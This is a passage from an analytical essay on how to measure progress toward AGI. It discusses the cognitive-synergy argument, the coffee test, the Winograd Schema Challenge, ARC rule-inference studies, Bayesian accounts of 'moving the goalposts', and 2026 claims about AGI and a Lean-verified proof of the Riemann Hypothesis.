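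But Rivière and Denain also report a result that counts against the third step. The Toyota Research Institute compared a robot model with broad prior training to specialists that had each learned a single task. Across 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the broadly trained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. It had also practised the tasks, and it isn't 60% of an AGI, but the specialists' narrower training gave them little advantage.

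Even if all four steps are correct, they matter more for comparing projects than for measuring progress within one. A team whose system goes from six components to eight should see its score rise from almost zero to a poor one. An outsider who sees only the two scores cannot tell whether the team added components or a shortcut. Goertzel accepted in the comments that people who trust an approach can measure progress within it, but he thought the hard part was measuring progress purely from what a system accomplishes.

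### Loosemore's restatement

Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, restated the problem in the comments below the essay. He imagined a function B that maps each possible design x to its behaviour B(x). If B is smooth, similar designs behave similarly, and a team can improve its system through small adjustments. Goertzel and Wigmore worried that a small change in mechanism could change behaviour dramatically. Loosemore added that a slight improvement in behaviour might require a massive change in mechanism, which a team making small adjustments might never find.

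A score can mislead partly because tests measure behaviour, while a builder who wants to know how much work remains needs to know how far the current design is from an AGI's. If B is not smooth, a system with a poor score could be one repair away from AGI, while the builders of a system with a good score might have to start again. Loosemore hoped to avoid this problem by staying close to the design of the human mind, because he thought evolution had found a region where B is fairly smooth. If he was right, test scores are better evidence about humanlike systems than about others.

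He also proposed that evaluators look at how a system acquired a skill. A robot that could make coffee would interest him only if it had learned a series of skills up to and including that one. Goertzel thought this sensible but said it could be gamed, since a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it step by step as it "matured".

A learning history would be useful even when nobody is trying to deceive. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed a set of household challenges, the Humanoid Olympics, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. He told Scientific American that robots had done almost all of them within three months. One company, Physical Intelligence, reported that most of its entries needed less than nine hours of task-specific training data. Its robot unlocked a lockbox and a door, but Rivière and Denain found no demonstration with other locks.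 It also turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those same locks. Someone who watched only the finished video could easily mistake this for a general ability to use keys.

An examiner can make Goertzel's trick harder by choosing the next skill only after the programmers have handed over the system. The programmers would then have to guess which skills to build in.

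### A landscape of scenarios

If any single test can mislead, researchers can use many. Adams and colleagues arranged their tests on a map of human development. One axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual ability, from an infant's perception and movement to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from cultural tools such as books.

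They placed seven scenarios on this map, each a family of tasks in a particular environment. The scenarios range from preschool play, picture books and video games to a high-school classroom and the coffee test, with Nilsson's goal of doing most paid jobs at the far end. In the preschool scenario, for example, one child moves a ball while another is out of the room, and the machine must say where the absent child thinks the ball is. Together, the tasks in each scenario should cover all 14 areas of competence on the paper's list. The machine should face an arbitrary preschool or textbook, so its developers cannot prepare for a particular one.

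The classroom scenario partly addresses the problem of missing components. The machine receives descriptions of objects and speech instead of raw video and sound, and hidden staff may supply those descriptions if software cannot. A system that can reason but cannot see can therefore still show how well it reasons. This works only for components that people can stand in for, and they could not easily replace a missing process for forming memories inside the machine.

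Goertzel co-wrote both this paper and the 2011 essay, but they are hard to reconcile. Under the paper's rule of thumb, good performance in half the areas of competence is very substantial progress. The essay implies that a system with half its components would do badly in almost every area. Both can be true if a system that performs well in half the areas already has nearly all its components. In that case, the rule would give a team evidence of progress only late in its project.

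### The four example tests in 2026

The essay's four examples of disputed tests were making coffee in an unfamiliar house, understanding stories, passing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game.

In the coffee test, as Adams and colleagues describe it, a robot knocks at the door, explains itself, finds the kitchen and supplies, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. They thought that most ten-year-olds could do this after a week of practice in various homes.

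The robots that have come closest to passing the test have each done part of it. According to Electronics360, a robot arm built by researchers in Edinburgh searched a kitchen for a mug, opening drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms, then mixed coffee and water in a pre-set ratio. Jacobs's *The age of household robots might finally be here* describes a demonstration in which Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, made espresso from start to finish, though not in a stranger's house.

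Robots now cope better with unfamiliar kitchens. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a Stanford and Caltech system in which GPT-6 Astra directs a humanoid robot. The robot explored a kitchen it had never seen, gathered up bags of coffee and threw away spoiled milk. In a second task, it worked out which drawer held someone's tablets and fetched them. Astra chose among five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and other software calculated the movements. The researchers say they needed no training data from that kitchen. They have shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and the robot paused for long periods while Astra planned the next step.

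Larger trials are less encouraging. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) reports 2 successes in 30 simulated trials of coffee preparation, and none in the 20 that involved setting up the mug or pressing the machine's button. According to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail about 88 per cent of household tasks. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), an investment manager's blog post, gives 2034 as the median forecast for a strict version of the test with three unfamiliar homes and no mistakes, but does not identify the forecasters.

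*A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, so current models can probably answer most questions about a short written story. But the elementary school curriculum also includes picture books, in which a reader has to tell from a still pose what a character is doing. GPT-5 scored only 4 out of 10 for visual processing, though newer models may do better. It also scored zero for long-term memory storage. A pupil with that weakness could answer questions with the book open but would struggle to build on last month's reading.

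Progress on video games is harder to judge. With a favourable harness, Astra completed almost all the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, but those games are turn-based. Adams and colleagues had in mind games as different as Pong and the three-dimensional shooter Doom, which a machine would play from the picture and sound, using an ordinary controller.

These results have not settled the old argument about which tests narrow methods can game. Someone who thought in 2011 that story understanding was the crux of AGI can conclude that language models are a long way toward it, while someone who thought narrow methods could game that test can cite the score of zero for memory as evidence. There is not yet a robot whose performance on the coffee test could support either side.

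### What would count against the argument

The argument gives a struggling project an excuse for almost any bad result. Suppose that a half-built system scores badly 95 per cent of the time if its design is sound and 99 per cent of the time if it is not. Someone who starts out 20 per cent confident that the design is sound should still be about 19 per cent confident after one bad score, and about 14 per cent confident after ten independent ones. The argument therefore weakens bad scores as an objection to a project, but it gives no reason to expect the project to succeed, so the initial 20 per cent needs support from other evidence.

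A team should no longer be able to blame low scores on missing components once the system is complete, but a team that adds the last of ten planned components and sees no improvement can decide that the system needs twelve. To guard against this, a team could publish in advance its list of components and the improvement it expects from completing the list. If the improvement did not come, that would be evidence against the design or the team's theory of synergy.

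Goertzel also suggested testing AGI systems on a wide variety of unannounced tasks, so that programmers could not prepare for them. He expected most systems to do very poorly until their components began to work together effectively, then to make a large jump and improve steadily after that. The prediction would be wrong if a system built from interacting components improved steadily from the start. ARC-AGI-3 scores did jump during 2026, but the benchmark's squared scoring rule exaggerates sudden gains, and there is no evidence that adding a missing component caused the jump.

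Another check is to remove components from a working system and see how much worse it performs. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a test of household robots, allows a small version of this. One component is Codex, a coding agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra and writes programs to control the robot. The other is a model that learned movements from demonstrations. *RobotAgentBench* tests five abilities separately, such as handling objects and recovering from mistakes. It also includes four open-ended scenarios, such as preparing dinner, in which the robot has to work out for itself what needs doing.

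| System | Average over the five abilities | Open-ended scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| Coding agent alone | 31.0 | 8.4 |
| Sum of the two scores | 49.0 | 9.4 |
| Both working together | 48.5 | 15.4 |

On the separate abilities, the combination scored about the sum of its two parts. On the open-ended scenarios it scored well above that sum, as expected from plain synergy when a task needs several abilities at once. Without the coding agent, the score on these scenarios fell to almost zero.

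However, this is weak evidence for synergy. Most of the extra score came from two scenarios, preparing dinner and getting ready to leave the house, on which Codex alone did unusually badly. Another coding agent, Google's Antigravity, had no learned model but did nearly as well on both as Codex did with one. The learned model may have made up for a weakness specific to Codex. The experiment also doesn't test tricky synergy, because Mao and colleagues did not enter a special-purpose machine for each chore.

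### Do language models refute it?

Language models have improved gradually across many abilities, which the argument would not lead us to expect. A critic can fairly ask why GPT-5 could program, write and do mathematics well when it lacked an ability as important as long-term memory storage.

An exchange below the essay strengthens the critic's case. A reader, Josh Jordan, suggested measuring progress with the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing text. Goertzel replied that small gains would come from slightly better statistical modelling, which he did not think led anywhere interesting. He thought dramatic gains would be really hard and intermediate progress might not be feasible at all. Language models learn by predicting text, and better prediction also allows better compression. Better statistical modelling has produced a wide range of useful abilities, many of them well short of human-level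 AGI, which is the kind of intermediate progress Goertzel doubted was possible by this route.

A defender can reply that the argument concerns integrated designs such as OpenCog, where a half-built version lacks components that the others need. Language models such as GPT-4 and its successor are complete systems of a different kind. A series of complete systems can improve smoothly even if half of an integrated system would be useless.

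The reply defends OpenCog but makes the claim much narrower. Goertzel and Wigmore had suggested that the difficulty of measuring progress was intrinsic to human-level AGI, whatever its components. If language models reached AGI through gradual gains, that would be false, and only certain designs would have this difficulty. An anonymous commenter had already suggested in 2011 that synergy might make progress hard to measure in OpenCog but not in other approaches. The broader claim would look much stronger if language models stopped improving until someone gave them a durable memory, and many other abilities then improved at once.

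A defender could instead call language models narrow AI, whose success the argument predicts. But GPT-6 Astra alone can play unfamiliar games, write programs and direct a robot around an unfamiliar kitchen. If such a model counts as narrow, a defender can dismiss any successful system as narrow and excuse any unsuccessful one as incomplete, so no test result short of AGI itself could count against the argument.

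## Disputes about how a test was passed

Sceptics can explain away a machine's high score, much as the builders of an unfinished AGI can explain away a low one. Sceptics usually argue that the machine passed in a way that does not need intelligence. Opponents often accuse them of moving the goalposts, that is, demanding something new each time a machine meets the old demand. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what people said about the test beforehand and on what anyone can find out about how the machine passed.

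### Chess

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon, three of the first AI researchers, reviewed the early chess programs and treated them as a sign of progress toward "complex and intelligent mechanisms". They thought anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

According to Dr. Dobb's, the mathematician Claude Shannon had calculated that a program would have to examine about 10¹²⁰ possible games to play perfectly by brute force, more than the number of atoms in the universe. The Computer History Museum says researchers recognised very early that brute-force search would not work on the hardware of the time. Good human players search very little, because they notice which few moves are worth considering. It seemed that a program would have to do something similar, so the three men designed theirs to imitate grandmasters.

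Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997 by searching far more than any person could. Its special-purpose chips examined about 200 million positions a second. Because Shannon's number, an estimate of how many chess games are possible, is too large for a complete search, Deep Blue looked only a limited number of moves ahead. It scored the resulting positions with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, then worked backward to choose a move, assuming that each side would play its best move.

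Chess became a weaker test of general intelligence between 1958 and 1997, even though its rules stayed the same. A machine without general intelligence had almost no chance of winning on the computers of 1958, but that chance rose as computers got faster. There was also little room to dispute how Deep Blue won, because its engineers had designed the search and could describe it. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes John McCarthy, another founder of the field, as concluding that chess "requires certain intellectual mechanisms and not others".

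*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives a different history. It says that researchers did not believe chess was essential to building an intelligent machine, since most people play it badly and are no less intelligent for it. The 1958 paper suggests that some researchers had higher hopes for chess. In any case, bad human players show only that someone can be intelligent without playing well. For chess to work as a test, playing well had to require intelligence, and Deep Blue played well without being intelligent.

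### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test based on working out what a pronoun refers to, which nearly everyone does without effort. His best-known example is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Readers take "it" to mean the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", they take it to mean the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis.

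A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it will score about 50 per cent if the examiners choose one sentence from each pair at random. The designers also excluded pairs that a program could solve by knowing which adjectives suit which nouns. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant, and one about a racecar going fast past a school bus, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Without these clues, it seemed that a program would need to know, for example, that an object doesn't fit if it is too big or its container is too small.

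*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), presented the test as an alternative to the Turing test. Morgenstern (2015), under the same title, also described it as a way to measure progress in commonsense reasoning. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best program got 58 per cent on a preliminary round of pronoun problems, and the organisers awarded no prize, according to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the schemas themselves to 2018, at 57.1 per cent. The record rose to 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November, compared with about 95 per cent for people. Both 2019 systems were language models trained first on very large collections of text and then on similar pronoun problems.

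In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, predicting that it would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5 per cent. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that programs should also have to explain their answers. The designers decided against this because they saw no clear way to mark the explanations.

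The test itself was also flawed, because some sentences broke its rule against clues from word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and "it" needs repairing. The answer can be guessed because people often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees. In 2018, a year before any model did well on the test, a team led by Trichelair reported 37 such sentences in the standard set of 273. These cannot account for the high scores on their own. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average about 57 per cent, so a model that scored 90 must have used much subtler patterns. In 2021 another team, led by Elazar, corrected for weak scoring rules and for clues in the data and in the models' training, and found that performance dropped significantly.

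Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the original designers, concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. The mistake, they argued, was to assume that a machine would have to use common sense to work out what "it" means, as people seem to do. As evidence that machines still lacked common sense, they cited language models that gave nonsensical answers, speech transcription that turned sensible speech into gibberish, and robots that understood very little of their surroundings.

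That was good evidence that the systems of the time lacked broad common sense. It is weaker evidence for their other suggestion, that solving the trophy sentence might not be progress toward it. Later language models, built on the same general approach, learned to write programs and answer questions about many subjects. Someone who took the 90 per cent score in 2019 as a sign that learning from text would lead to wider abilities was closer to the truth than someone who saw only a trick. Although the challenge failed as a test of whether machines had acquired common sense, it may have worked better as a test of progress.

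### The rules behind ARC answers

With Deep Blue, anyone could find out how the machine had won. A language model's route to an answer is much harder to see. A group at the Santa Fe Institute that includes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tried to learn something about it by asking models to state the rule they had used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set in the style of ARC-AGI-1 but simpler, with 30 puzzles on each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each model had to produce the output grid and describe the rule in words. The team then sorted the rules into three classes:

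- intended, if the rule used the concept the puzzle was about;
- unintended, if it fitted all the examples in some other way;
- incorrect, if it did not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, Claude found the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples only because the text version of the puzzle represents each colour with an arbitrary digit, and it produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, a similar rule about numbers gave Claude the right grid.

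The table gives results for models that used a medium amount of reasoning and could run Python code. The figures for intended rules cover all 480 puzzles, whether or not the grid was correct. The figures for text combine the study's separate percentages for correct and incorrect grids.

| Model | Correct grids, text | Intended rules, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
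| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Human participants, who worked from images, got 73 per cent of the grids right. On text, o3's accuracy was slightly higher than theirs and 20 percentage points higher than Claude's. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, and o3 found the intended rule no more often than Claude did. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid, partly because they misread the size of the grid, so accuracy understated how often they found the rule.

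The comparison with people is less certain than the comparison between models. About 7 per cent of the correct human answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but the team could not classify the rules for another 19 per cent. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since 91 per cent of the human rules that the team could classify were intended. People also never saw the digits, and nobody has tested whether they would take similar shortcuts if they did.

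The rule a model gives may not be the one it used, though the stated rule matched the grid in more than 90 per cent of the cases the team checked. A small experiment with GPT-5.2 avoids this problem. The team replaced the ten digits in the ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "#", which should make no difference to someone who sees objects and colours. Over two runs, the model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. Unfamiliar symbols may simply be harder for a model to process, but the drop is consistent with the suspicion that it had adapted to the standard digits.

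Researchers can also disagree about what makes a rule unintended. Several rules can fit the same three examples. In the study, the intended rule is the one that uses objects and spatial relations, because the puzzles are meant to test the core knowledge that people share. A researcher who thinks all rules that predict the next grid are equally good would object only to the rules that failed. Some unintended rules did fail on the test grid, and others would fail on small variations of the puzzle, so there are practical as well as theoretical reasons to prefer the intended rule.

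Two follow-ups tested newer models. In one, *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to solve puzzles and to use each puzzle's rule in five other ways: write a program for it, judge whether new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work back from an output to an input. On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the models produced the right grid for 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles, but succeeded at all five other tasks for 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles, they succeeded at all five for 1 to 8 per cent.

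The drop is less severe than it sounds, because a model that succeeded at each use 90 per cent of the time, independently, would succeed at all five only 59 per cent of the time. The study gives no human scores for the five uses, and many people who can solve the puzzles could not write a program for them. The researchers also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had succeeded at all five uses. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials with five different uses, and in 20.2 per cent of trials that repeated a single use five times. Much of the trouble on those puzzles therefore seems to be ordinary unreliability rather than an inability to transfer the rule to a new use. The ranking of the models is more informative, because Kimi K2.5 produced fewer correct grids than MiniMax M2.5 but succeeded at all five uses almost twice as often. The usual ARC score would not show this difference.

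The other follow-up gives some support to the view that the models form abstractions. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, and used them to test models whose internal workings they could examine. The best model got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If a model either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it completely, the two figures would be about the same. But inside the models, puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar representations even when their rules and scenes were quite different. The representations were grouped more by operation than by concepts such as "inside and outside". The models seem to have abstractions that carry over from one puzzle to another, though not mainly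 the ones the puzzles were designed to test.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

Mitchell's group is an obvious target for the charge because it appears to have counted models' failures as evidence but not their passes. In 2023, GPT-4 did badly on ConceptARC, and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) cited the results as support for the view that a large gap in abstract reasoning remained between people and machines. Two years later, o3 did about as well as people, and the group said that accuracy was not enough.

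Giving failures more weight than passes is consistent if nearly every system with an ability would pass the test and some systems without it would pass too. But the 2025 study also found models that understood a rule and still drew the wrong grid, which makes failures weaker evidence as well, perhaps including some of GPT-4's failures on images. The group published that result even though it favored the models, and researchers who only wanted to deny the models' abilities would have had little reason to look for it.

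The invented numbers for the coffee test also show how much a pass should change someone's mind about the test itself. A robot that is not real progress passes 5 per cent of the time under theory A and 60 per cent under theory B. The theories agree on everything else. If an onlooker thinks the two theories are equally likely, theory A is true in 500 of 1,000 imagined cases.

| | Theory A true | Theory B true | Total |
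|---|---|---|---|
| Real progress, robot passes | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| No real progress, robot passes | 20 | 240 | 260 |
| All passes | 100 | 320 | 420 |
| All failures | 400 | 180 | 580 |

When the robot passes, the onlooker should consider only the 420 cases with a pass. The robot is real progress in 160 of them, so the onlooker's belief in progress rises from 20 to 38 per cent. Theory B is true in 320 of them, so the belief that the test is easy to game rises from 50 to 76 per cent. The same result therefore makes the onlooker think better of the robot and worse of the test.

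The loss of trust affects the next robot. Suppose a different team enters a robot that also has a 20 per cent chance of being real progress. If it passes, the onlooker should raise that estimate only to about 30 per cent, although an identical pass justified 38 per cent the first time. The second team may feel that the onlooker has moved the goalposts, but the lower figure only reflects what the onlooker learned from the first result.

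In the same table, if the robot had failed, belief in theory B would have dropped to 31 per cent and belief in progress to 7. Anyone who trusts a test less after a pass must therefore have been ready to trust it more after a failure. A pass also raises belief in progress under either theory, though only from 20 to 25 per cent under theory B, so a sceptic who decides that the test was easier than expected has a reason to be less impressed by the result, but not to ignore it completely.

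A sceptic's revised view of what a test shows is not legitimate if no possible result would have counted as evidence. Someone who would have said "no progress" whether the machine passed or failed is treating the likelihood ratio as 1, and so cannot fairly cite earlier machines' failures as evidence either. One way to check is to ask sceptics before the next trial which result would change their minds, and roughly by how much.

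Revision is also illegitimate if the only support for the new demand is a wish to resist the conclusion. Hofstadter's objection to the Winograd schemas had better support, because he made it eight years before the pass and it followed from a general view of what understanding language involves. An objection made after a pass can also be sound, but it needs its own evidence, such as the lower scores that Elazar's team found after correcting the Winograd test, or the drop in GPT-5.2's score when symbols replaced digits. It also helps if the sceptic applies the new demand to people, as Mitchell's group did when it classified human rules. For example, a sceptic who asks machines to explain how they understood a pronoun should first check that ordinary readers can do it.

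Designers who replace a beaten test should meet the same standard. The ARC Prize Foundation has released three versions of its benchmark, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between current AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target". That phrase could excuse any change, but the foundation has given reasons for its changes. It has kept its definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It still gives the beaten versions credit, and one reason to replace them was that traces of ARC material appeared in Gemini 3's reasoning. It also stated in advance that beating the third version means matching human efficiency on games the system has never seen, though whether Astra has done so depends on the harness.

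The foundation's case is weaker when it cites a new version's low launch scores. Its designers look for tasks that people can do and current systems cannot, so a new version will start with low scores as long as any such tasks exist. Those scores prove that the designers found a gap, but they are little evidence of how large the gap is or whether it matters. How hard the designers had to search would be better evidence, and the foundation could report how many kinds of task it rejected because machines could already do them. If that number grew with each version, it would be a sign of progress even if launch scores stayed close to zero.

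*ARC Prize 2025* says that the benchmark "must continue to evolve" and that the yearly competition will run until someone beats the benchmark with a public solution. This is a clear condition for awarding a prize, but not for accepting that machines have closed the gap, because a company could build a system that learned as efficiently as people do and keep its methods secret. To decide when the gap has closed, the foundation would need to say in advance how long its designers would have to search without finding a task that ordinary people can do and machines cannot.

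## Disputes about what an accepted result shows

People can accept a result and still disagree about what it means. In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that machines already have human-level intelligence. Their critics agreed that language models do well on many tests and have solved some open problems in mathematics, but rejected that conclusion.

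### The *Nature* essay

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks based their case on a "cascade of evidence", a series of increasingly hard tests that language models have passed. As commentators describe it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Turing would have been satisfied that current systems are intelligent. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) reports that the essay starts from his 1950 paper.
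2. The best systems can do many of the clever things people do, and are not limited to one kind of task.
3. People have come to expect more of AGI than they should. *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent* gives perfection as an example.
4. If one compares machines with people fairly and avoids "anthropocentric biases", today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes this conclusion.

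The third step is partly right, because people make mistakes too and nobody is good at everything. But "not perfect" can describe either a system that sometimes forgets, as people do, or one that cannot store new memories at all. GPT-5's score of zero suggested that it was the second kind.

According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, the essay also attributes some people's denial that machines are intelligent to fear of social upheaval, which Turing had called a "heads in the sand" response. Fear may motivate some sceptics, but pointing to it doesn't answer those who give reasons for their view.

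In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on benchmarks. They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs are new to them, but this does not show that they can reason flexibly about anything else.

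Their best evidence is a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident answers, even when the input described the evidence as uncertain.

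One can draw two conclusions from such a study. The first is that a system that works differently from a person will probably behave differently in untested situations. Both sides can check this, and in the news study the difference appeared in behaviour once the researchers examined confidence and reasons as well as verdicts. The second is that a system that works differently is not intelligent, even if it behaves like a person in every situation. No test of behaviour could settle that claim. The critics themselves cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with that definition, which does not depend on how the agent works.

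The critics' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. They also note that only a minority of firms report worthwhile returns from AI. But Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast, and firms can fail to profit from a capable system because it is expensive, badly integrated or legally risky.

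The two sides disagree about how far one can generalise from success on tests. We normally assume that a person who does well on many varied tests will also cope with tasks the tests didn't include. Chen and colleagues think it would be biased to treat machines differently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the difference is justified, because people who pass a test have similar minds and a machine may have passed it in another way. Evidence about unfamiliar tasks could bring the two sides closer, provided that the critics are making only the first of the two claims above.

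*Turing cycles* objects instead that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The post concludes that the question is a bigger problem than the answer. The slip matters because a system that can do more than one kind of task has some generality, but many people expect an AGI to match a competent adult at nearly everything.

### The claims about Astra

Seven months later, two executives said that AGI had arrived, or probably had, with GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said, "AGI has arrived." Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. The AGI Society observed on 10 September that neither had named a definition,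 a test or a standard of evidence.

Without a definition, nobody can say exactly which premise a sceptic would have to reject. The AGI Society therefore compared Astra with a long list of tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, METR's measure of task length, video games, robotics, scientific discovery and driving. Gary Marcus, one of the three critics of the *Nature* essay, had answered Huang with another test, a set of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed.

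Astra's scores varied widely across benchmarks. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra scored 57.2 per cent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions. These percentages are not on a common scale, so they don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer. But readers who consider hard mathematics the best sign of intelligence will think Astra has little left to demonstrate, while those who think an AGI should handle ordinary office software reliably will notice that it failed more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks.

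Other entries on the list need interpretation before anyone can say whether a system passes. The Lovelace test, for example, requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain by its design. On a loose reading, Astra would pass easily, because OpenAI's engineers could not trace how it arrived at a particular poem. On a strict reading it would fail, because the engineers could reply that they designed it to learn from a vast amount of text and that such systems produce poems. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well the system performs, so "we're there" would need two answers.

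Several parts of the comparison had no direct evidence. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It noted that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. No robot has completed the whole coffee test, with or without Astra. Someone who assumes that a newer model can do whatever its predecessors could will credit Astra with some of these untested abilities. The assumption is usually safe for conversation, but it gives no reason to think Astra would pass tests that no earlier model has passed.

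The AGI Society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. If one system excels at one task and another system excels at a second, it doesn't follow that any system excels at both. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the argument, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The result is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but only the formalising and verifying are evidence about Astra.

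### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part ½. If the hypothesis is true, the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as they could be. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject.

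Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and expressed "full confidence" in it. The volunteers had checked four things:

1. The hypothesis is stated correctly. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of it that experts had examined.
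2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Each step is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

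The third check matters because a flawless proof of the wrong theorem would pass the fourth.

Later checks also support the proof. Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT both checked successfully. Around the start of December, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported technical quibbles but no documented error that would refute the proof.

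Mathematicians have checked the proof much more thoroughly than they have understood it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright in ordinary mathematical language. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on 2 December that tries to isolate the main idea. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. The prize rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

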